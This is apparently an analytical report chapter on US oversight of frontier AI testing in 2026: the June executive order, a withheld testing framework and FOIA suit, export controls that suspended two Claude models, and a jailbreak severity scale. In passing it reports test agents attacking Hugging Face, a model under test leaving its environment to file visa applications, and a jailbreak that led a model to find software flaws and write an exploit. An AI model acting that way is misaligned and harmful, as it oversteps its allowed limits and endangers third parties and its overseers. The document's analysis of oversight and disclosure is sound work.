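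Confidentiality helps persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, and some results are dangerous to publish. But it also means that readers learn less about the weaknesses of the American models that CAISI tests by agreement than about those of Chinese models. As with the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges, publishing aggregate figures would help without identifying any model. The most useful figure would be how often developers changed something in response to the results.

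### What Executive Order 14409 provides

According to Mondaq, the administration changed its view of government testing because of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Before the June order, Trump nearly signed a stricter one. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft that reportedly would have asked developers to share certain models with the government for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly objected that it would hold back American companies competing with China.

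Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create two things. One is a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations and sets the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework for developers, under which they can do the following:

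- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design both. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part. That institute's director has a consulting role in designing the framework,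 but the order doesn't require the NSA to consult him or her about a particular model.

An intelligence agency such as the NSA knows more than a civilian one about how states attack computers, and it can compare a model with methods it could never publish. It also collects software flaws for its own operations, so a developer that lets it examine a model good at finding such flaws may be helping those operations.

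The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also doesn't call for test results. A developer can give the government access to its model to run the government's own benchmark, without handing over system card drafts or internal scores. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn how its model compares with a standard that it may not be allowed to describe to anyone else.

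The government's 30-day access period comes before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between that release and the public launch. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might get it on 2 October or in December. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's access period.

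The order makes developers' access arrangements subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on use and disclosure. These requirements address companies' main reasons for withholding access. However, under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from a government laboratory could not sue on the basis of the order and would need to rely on a contract or a separate law.

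Section 3 also cannot be used as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and the order does not change any powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two Claude models.

### The framework nobody outside may read

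An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, and its *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying that even when things are unclassified, the administration won't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Officials went through it with companies at staff-level meetings, but uninvited companies did not know what it contained.

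*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the framework applies to certain models whose developers don't release their code to the public. The order contains no such limit. If Allen is right, the framework leaves out models that can't be recalled once published, which would be a strange gap in a system built around early access.

The order also called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It was due on 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the White House announced it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse handles software flaws that AI can find, rather than access to the AI models themselves, which the framework covers. A developer testing a new model might deal with both the clearinghouse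 and the framework, because the test could reveal a flaw in someone else's product.

Companies that share vulnerabilities through the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse appear to depend on the liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When the clearinghouse opened, a senior official said that without the Act's renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy says the Act protects companies that share information but doesn't authorise the government to set up or run the clearinghouse.

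Classifying the threshold has a clear purpose, since an attacker could use it to learn what the NSA can measure. The argument for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. Developers outside the meetings can't prepare for a process they haven't seen, and allied governments can't tell what an American review covers. Independent evaluators might also duplicate the government's tests or fail to test what the government leaves out.

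### Who can obtain what a company hands over

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Two exemptions matter most for safety test results.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's score doesn't become classified just because the developer emails it to CAISI. But if government specialists test the model with secret questions, they can classify the result, and a company that accepts it under secrecy terms might not be free to publish it.

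Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside. For decades, when companies were required to supply information, most courts let agencies withhold it under the exemption only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's food stamp sales. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information remains confidential without such an assurance.

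Courts had already protected voluntary safety reports, which gives AI developers a very close precedent. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group wanted reports on nuclear plant safety that an industry institute had given the regulator on condition that they stay private. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC ruled that information provided voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. It reasoned that disclosure would make companies less willing to cooperate.

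The same court applied the 2019 ruling to safety tests in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). A passengers' group had sought documents that Boeing submitted while trying to return the 737 MAX to service after two crashes killed 346 people. Despite strong public interest in the tests, the court let the agency use Exemption 4 to withhold the documents and official comments that would have revealed their contents.

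The developer in the earlier example, whose unreleased model scored 62% on a private biology test, could expect roughly the following treatment if someone requested the government's records.

| Record held by the government | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer's private report of the 62% score | Exempt, especially if officials promised confidentiality |
| The same score after the developer publishes it | No longer confidential |
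| CAISI's own score from testing the model | Uncertain; exempt as far as it reveals what the company supplied |
| A score on the NSA's secret benchmark | Exempt while properly classified |
| General rules for taking part | Hard to withhold as commercial information, since officials wrote them |

The third row matters because CAISI's agreements centre on access to models. If officials produce a result themselves, the government hasn't obtained it from a company in the ordinary sense. A developer could still argue that the result reveals confidential facts about its model, as Boeing's documents did about its aircraft. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI evaluation, so a careful developer would ask for an agreement that covers results derived from its model as well as the material it supplies.

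FOIA exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. For commercial information, the Trade Secrets Act does require it, by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and similar business information learned on the job unless a law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. A company can't sue under the Act itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully. Agencies are also expected to warn a company before releasing commercial information the company has marked as confidential.

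These rules mainly restrict disclosure to outsiders and do far less to restrict how the government uses the information internally. Unless a contract or another statute forbids it, one agency may pass a test result to another, use it to write a regulation or treat it as a reason to investigate. FOIA doesn't allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, and courts can order disclosure in a lawsuit. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to the government about an important fact commits a federal crime, even if it volunteered the information. The "use" restrictions promised in the June order could therefore matter more to a developer than secrecy, but only companies inside the framework know what those restrictions are.

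### Protect Democracy against the cyber director

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August 2026, along with the names of the participants, their terms and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that administers export controls. The group asked for a quick release because developers launch new models every few weeks, and the government might review several more under secret rules before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

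The complaint compares the government's conduct with the companies'. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Within roughly six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Evaluators trying to prevent another such attack could read these documents, but they couldn't find out whether the federal framework tested for the same behaviour.

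In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused all of it in a letter of 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which lists the withheld records and the legal reason for withholding each one.

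| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 3 covers material that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity Act as that statute. Exemption 5 protects internal government communications, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

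The government's case is strongest on the 28 messages. It says the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and businesses usually keep such lists private. Naming the power companies or banks that have an unreleased model capable of hacking could also make them targets. But the government helped choose these partners, and the public has an interest in knowing how it chose them. A list of selection criteria would show this without naming any customers.

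The seven-page framework is harder to protect from disclosure. Officials described it as unclassified in August, and the order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. They may have classified it later, which the rules permit even after a FOIA request if a senior official reviews the document individually. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The order that governs classification uses "serious damage" for secret material and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret, so the phrase doesn't show which level officials assigned. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, and an anonymous official's remark to reporters probably won't bind the government in court.

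The other two grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 Act exempts cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government. Procedures written by officials don't easily fit that description, although parts of them might describe defensive measures. Exemption 5 applies to communications within the government and generally doesn't cover a final policy an agency has adopted. Officials completed the framework and explained it to companies with their own interests at stake. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat submissions by such interested outsiders as internal communications.

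The government also claims that it can't separate a releasable passage from any of the 60 pages. That is plausible for a short email listing customers, but it would be surprising for a seven-page set of procedures, which presumably has at least a heading or a definition already public in the order.

The draft order of 24 May is the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It predates both programmes, coming three days after the White House withdrew the earlier version and nine days before Trump signed the final one. Exemption 5 protects material such as discussions with government lawyers about a draft. The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Written terms may not exist, or the search may have missed them.

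Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge can require a fuller explanation, read the documents privately, order the release of some passages or accept the refusal. For now, the case shows developers that the government is prepared to vigorously protect information about their customers. The public has so far learned only a title, some dates and a page count from the case.

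### The GPT-5.6 Sol request and the meaning of voluntary

In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved partners. Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing the model, but objected that the request was excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI and the government negotiated a private agreement in late June to restrict distribution to government-vetted partners. It makes the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff has reason to believe but has not yet proved.

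The timing casts doubt on the claim that the framework governed these decisions. The government's index dates the first message about trusted partners to 25 June and the framework to 31 July. Officials were therefore clearing recipients for a "covered model" (the index's term) five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The messages may concern OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

Those who think participation is voluntary in name only point to the risks of refusing. By late June, every developer had seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic's models with ninety minutes' notice. The government is also a large customer, and its agencies can open investigations or withhold favours. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies for setting limits on how their technology could be used. In a headline, Ropes & Gray calls the June order a voluntary framework with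 "mandatory implications".

Anthropic has warned investors that government bodies could single it out through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions or visa actions, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about testing, because Anthropic linked the risk to its political engagement and public positions, not to refusing access to a model, and because companies tend to list even remote risks in such filings.

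The government can reply that no law obliges a developer to take part. The order sets no penalty, disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no duty that a prosecutor could enforce. Companies also gain specialist testing, early warning of flaws and a better chance of avoiding an embarrassing launch. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements with CAISI after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, when refusing would have been comparatively easy. Their decision to continue is better evidence that they were willing than any statement made in the summer of 2026.

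A request can be legally voluntary and still leave a company little practical choice. The Sol case suggests pressure, because OpenAI complied while calling the request excessive. That doesn't prove the government made a threat, since OpenAI may have feared an export order, wanted the government's goodwill or preferred a delay to an argument. If a developer openly declined and suffered nothing for it, that would suggest companies have a practical choice, but no such case is publicly known.

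This uncertainty affects the information companies share as well as the release. A company that expects a bad result to bring restrictions has a reason to test less before officials arrive, or to describe a model's abilities cautiously. Published criteria would reduce that incentive, because developers would know which findings lead to a restriction and how to get it lifted. Skadden thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and that possibility gives companies another reason to be careful about the precedents they set.

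### The October statement on incident reporting

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Five days later, the force said in a statement that all AI companies must give notice of security incidents and remedy them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

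Visa applications submitted by an AI model prompted the Trump administration to mandate AI incident reporting. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 19 applications through a public form in August and one in May, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected.

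This was incident reporting in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, but the event was also a finding from testing before release. A developer that notices an agent leaving its test environment may not know whether to discuss it with other researchers as an odd result or report it to the government as an incident. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from the force's leaders that they would not accept late notification, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

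The October statement described reporting as a national security obligation, but named no means of enforcement and no penalties. None of the published accounts identifies a statute that authorizes it. A president can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. Under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills, a president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution. The White House accord of September doesn't create a legal duty either, because it has no legal force.

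Officials soon described the duty more cautiously. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the force's chairman, gave a television interview about holding developers responsible. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes mandatory reporting in that interview as something the force was still considering. That description fits the legal position better than the 9 October statement.

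The administration could try to give the demand a legal basis, perhaps through the Defense Production Act. Biden used that act to require red-team results, but Trump dropped the method on his first day in office. Congress could also pass a law that defines an incident, sets a deadline and limits how officials may use a report. Companies may well report without such a law, for the same practical reasons that led OpenAI to change the release of Sol. But they would rely on general secrecy law and whatever terms they had negotiated, since the statement came with no published protection against enforcement or lawsuits.

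Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These categories include much of what developers find in ordinary safeguard tests. The force's 120 days, counted from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, end on 12 February 2027.

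## Export controls, weapons treaties and the suspension of two Claude models

The Super Intelligence Force cited no statute for its October demand that companies report incidents. The Commerce Department cited one in June 2026 when, after a jailbreak report reached officials, it applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Export law therefore affects the sharing of test findings in two ways. It can restrict what a developer sends abroad or tells a foreign colleague, and a government that learns of a bad finding can use the law to take a product off the market.

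### Eighteen days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had raised the matter with senior officials.

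Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. In the wording that Bloomberg saw, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The licence requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no licence, so it worked as a ban.

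The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public (Fable 5); Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
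| 12 June | Lutnick imposed the licence requirement | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted listed partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public (Fable 5); selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about a day longer. The "two-week" figure in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is accurate only for the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

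Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Commerce does not appear to have published any evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak finding was a weak reason for a worldwide suspension.

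Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick's letter of 30 June is based on. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity to it. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but gave no criteria, notice period or way to appeal.

In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to major models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and send them threat reports before publication. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

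Both models were already on the market, so the case did not involve sharing before release, but it affects what developers can expect when they share test results. A company deciding whether to tell the government about a narrow jailbreak now knows that a similar report led to nearly three weeks of lost sales for Anthropic. No company is known to have withheld a finding for this reason. The dispute also led to unusually specific promises to share test information, but these were made to end a suspension and so were hardly voluntary in the usual sense.

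The order's legal theory would apply equally to a model still in testing. If giving a foreign national access to a model is an export, a developer might need a licence before its foreign staff could red-team the model.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and potential military uses. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a production procedure. Whether it needs a licence depends mainly on a control list, which sets out the controlled items and the destinations for which they need a licence. Unlisted items usually don't need one, unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or are intended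 for a forbidden use such as a weapons programme.

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because the person can take the knowledge abroad. A conversation can be a release, so an engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled process to a French colleague on a work visa has exported it to France. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons.

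Two exclusions matter most for safety research. The first covers published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for instance from a website, a library or an open conference. The second covers fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics. The results must be of a kind ordinarily published and shared widely, and the researchers must intend to publish them and must not have accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Research at a company laboratory can qualify, but a confidential product test probably does not.

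A developer that publishes a method in a system card therefore takes it outside the regulations. If it sends the same text to three foreign competitors under a confidentiality agreement, neither exclusion applies, and it must check whether the method is controlled. Confidential sharing is safer when information is hazardous, but export law protects it less than it protects publication. Publishing dangerous material to avoid needing a licence is still unwise, because other laws apply.

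### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for transactions that might not otherwise require one. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

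The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Neither provision establishes that using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power.

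Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best available reply, which is that access might eventually give away the technology itself if a foreign laboratory can copy a model through its answers, a process called distillation. But the EAR already deal with a similar risk in object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person inside the country is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why possible distillation should make a chatbot's answer a controlled release when possible reconstruction does not make object code one.

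The order's breadth raises a separate problem, because the military intelligence provision concerns named countries such as China and Russia, whereas the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

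There are good reasons for wanting a power to suspend access to AI models quickly, but they don't show that Congress has granted it. The government's defenders can say that speed mattered more than procedure. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that it is more cautious to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

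Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. If it does not rule, the next developer to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary list entry with technical criteria, so that developers would at least know which models cause concern.

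Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor cited by Harvard Law Review, has proposed a different theory, under which an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Lutnick's letter didn't rely on this theory, but it is the one that matters most for test records, because they are full of models' answers.

### Five items from one test report

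Suppose an American developer prepares a report on an unreleased model and wants to send it to colleagues abroad. The report contains the 62% score on the private biology test, a detailed method, a working exploit that the model wrote for a flaw in office software, and a protocol for synthesising a toxin. Someone also proposes attaching the model's weights.

| Item | Could sending it abroad need a US licence? | What could change the answer |
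|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Not ordinarily | Sanctions against the recipient |
| Test method | Rarely | A blacklisted recipient, or details needed to make a listed item |
| Working exploit | Possibly | Whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw |
| Synthesis protocol | Yes, if it adds unpublished know-how about a listed toxin | Earlier publication of the same steps |
| Model weights | Usually not under the present list | A company-specific letter, or a new list entry |

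The score isn't technology in the EAR's sense, because nobody can use it to build or operate anything. The method comes closer, since a fine-tuning recipe that raises a model's score is arguably information for developing a model. But the list has no separate entry for models, so the recipe can be sent to most recipients without a licence.

The main exception is the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Sending them technology may require a licence even if the technology is not on the control list. Commerce added the Chinese developer Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on sharing safety information. An American developer can publish a test method that Zhipu then reads, but may need a licence to email Zhipu an unpublished one.

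The entry relevant to the exploit covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly programs that evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to take data or run an attacker's instructions. Commerce excludes information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to the people who will fix it, or to respond to a cyber incident. The developer could therefore send the exploit to the foreign company that makes the office software. The exclusion less clearly covers sending it to a foreign AI competitor as an example of what models can now do, though a separate licence exception permits many such transfers. A jailbreak prompt does not fit easily under this entry, because it makes a model answer rather than attacking a computer.

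The synthesis protocol is the most likely to need a licence. The list covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, some of which requires a licence even for export to Canada. Steps that anyone can find in journals are not controlled, but the model is useful because it provides troubleshooting that the journals leave out. It should not matter that a machine wrote the text, because the definition depends on what the information is for. Material about agents developed as weapons can also fall under the State Department's stricter arms regulations.

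A recipient who only wants to understand a test result doesn't need the model's weights, which are not test information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. BIS could still control a single company's weights by sending it a letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person access to weights would probably count as releasing technology, unlike giving them access to a chatbot.

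None of this protects a developer that knows the recipient is working on chemical or biological weapons, because the EAR then require a licence for any item they cover, however ordinary. In other cases, the items most likely to raise export-control problems are the exploit and the protocol, which normal security practice or the Frontier Model Forum's biology tiers would restrict to a few recipients anyway.

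### European and British export law

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 also covers technology sent by email or made available online to someone outside the Union. It has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a laboratory in Paris can explain a listed process to a Canadian employee in the building without exporting it. If the employee opens a file describing the process in Toronto, that is an export. The regulation excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research. National authorities issue the licences and can require one for unlisted technology by telling the exporter that the technology may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. A general authorisation covers most listed items going to close partners such as the United States, Britain and Japan.

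British law works similarly under the Export Control Act 2002 and a 2008 order, with a control list largely inherited from the EU. It also lacks a general deemed-export rule, but passing technology to someone inside Britain can require a licence if the provider knows it is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

Neither system appears to have treated a chatbot's answer as an export of the model behind it. But holding the meeting in London doesn't exempt a developer from the American rules, because technology of US origin stays subject to the EAR after it leaves the country. Releasing a controlled protocol to an Indian colleague in London can count as a re-export to India.

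### What weapons treaties forbid

Many of the entries on these lists carry out international commitments against the spread of weapons, which reach companies through national law.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Relevant duty | How it reaches a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | States that have joined | Not to help any state or international organisation acquire biological weapons | National criminal law and export controls |
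| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | States that have joined | Not to help anyone do what the convention prohibits | Criminal laws that each member must pass |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I (1968) | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Not to help states without nuclear weapons make or acquire them | Nuclear secrecy and export laws |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Not to support non-state groups seeking such weapons; to outlaw their efforts and control related materials | National laws, including export controls |
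| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Nobody, legally; 42 states take part | To apply agreed control lists at national discretion | Entries copied into US, EU and British lists |

The conventions differ in whose weapons programmes they forbid countries to assist. The Biological Weapons Convention bans assistance to states and international organisations, and a separate clause bans transferring the weapons to any recipient. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping "anyone". The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in response to the danger of terrorists obtaining weapons, and the resolution also binds countries that have not joined the treaties. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists, so it can apply to written instructions as well as chemicals and equipment.

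In the United States, anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation acquire a biological weapon commits a federal crime. The rules on nuclear information are stricter. The government has long argued that, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. This would be an exception to the ordinary limits on what officials can classify. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts have never fully tested the argument. A developer whose model gives a plausible answer about weapon design should assume that it may not be free to share that answer.

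None of the five instruments forbids sharing a summary result. They are aimed at help with making or acquiring weapons, and a score of 62% contains no material, design or procedure. The biological and chemical weapons conventions also protect the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The law would become relevant if a developer recommended the model to someone it knew was building a weapon, because the offence would lie in knowingly helping that person.

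The history of the intrusion-software entry shows the risk of drafting control lists loosely. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added the entry in 2013 to restrict the sale of spying tools. Security researchers objected that it would also slow the reporting of software flaws across borders. The states did not agree to exclude vulnerability disclosure and incident response until December 2017. If governments add AI models or jailbreaks to their lists, they could include such exclusions from the start.

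### The jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed way to measure how serious the Amazon finding was. Outside testers had already faced this problem. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, the safety non-profit he leads, but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for fixes. During the suspension, CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government create one place to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and choose a proportionate response.

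When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting a common severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak technique on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that significantly speeds up experts | Existing tools can do the same |
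| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | One prompt produces a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no repair is possible soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

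Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have rated highly. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating therefore applies only to a particular date, and anyone who shares one should say which tools the assessors used for comparison.

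The Amazon finding would apparently have been rated CJS-0 on this scale, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. An agreed score might have calmed officials, but Anthropic had made the same argument in its own defence before it published the scale. An independent body would need to repeat the comparison for the score to be very credible. The scale could also rate a danger common to the whole industry as informational, because if several companies' public models share a weakness, each company can point to the others as proof that its own jailbreak adds nothing.

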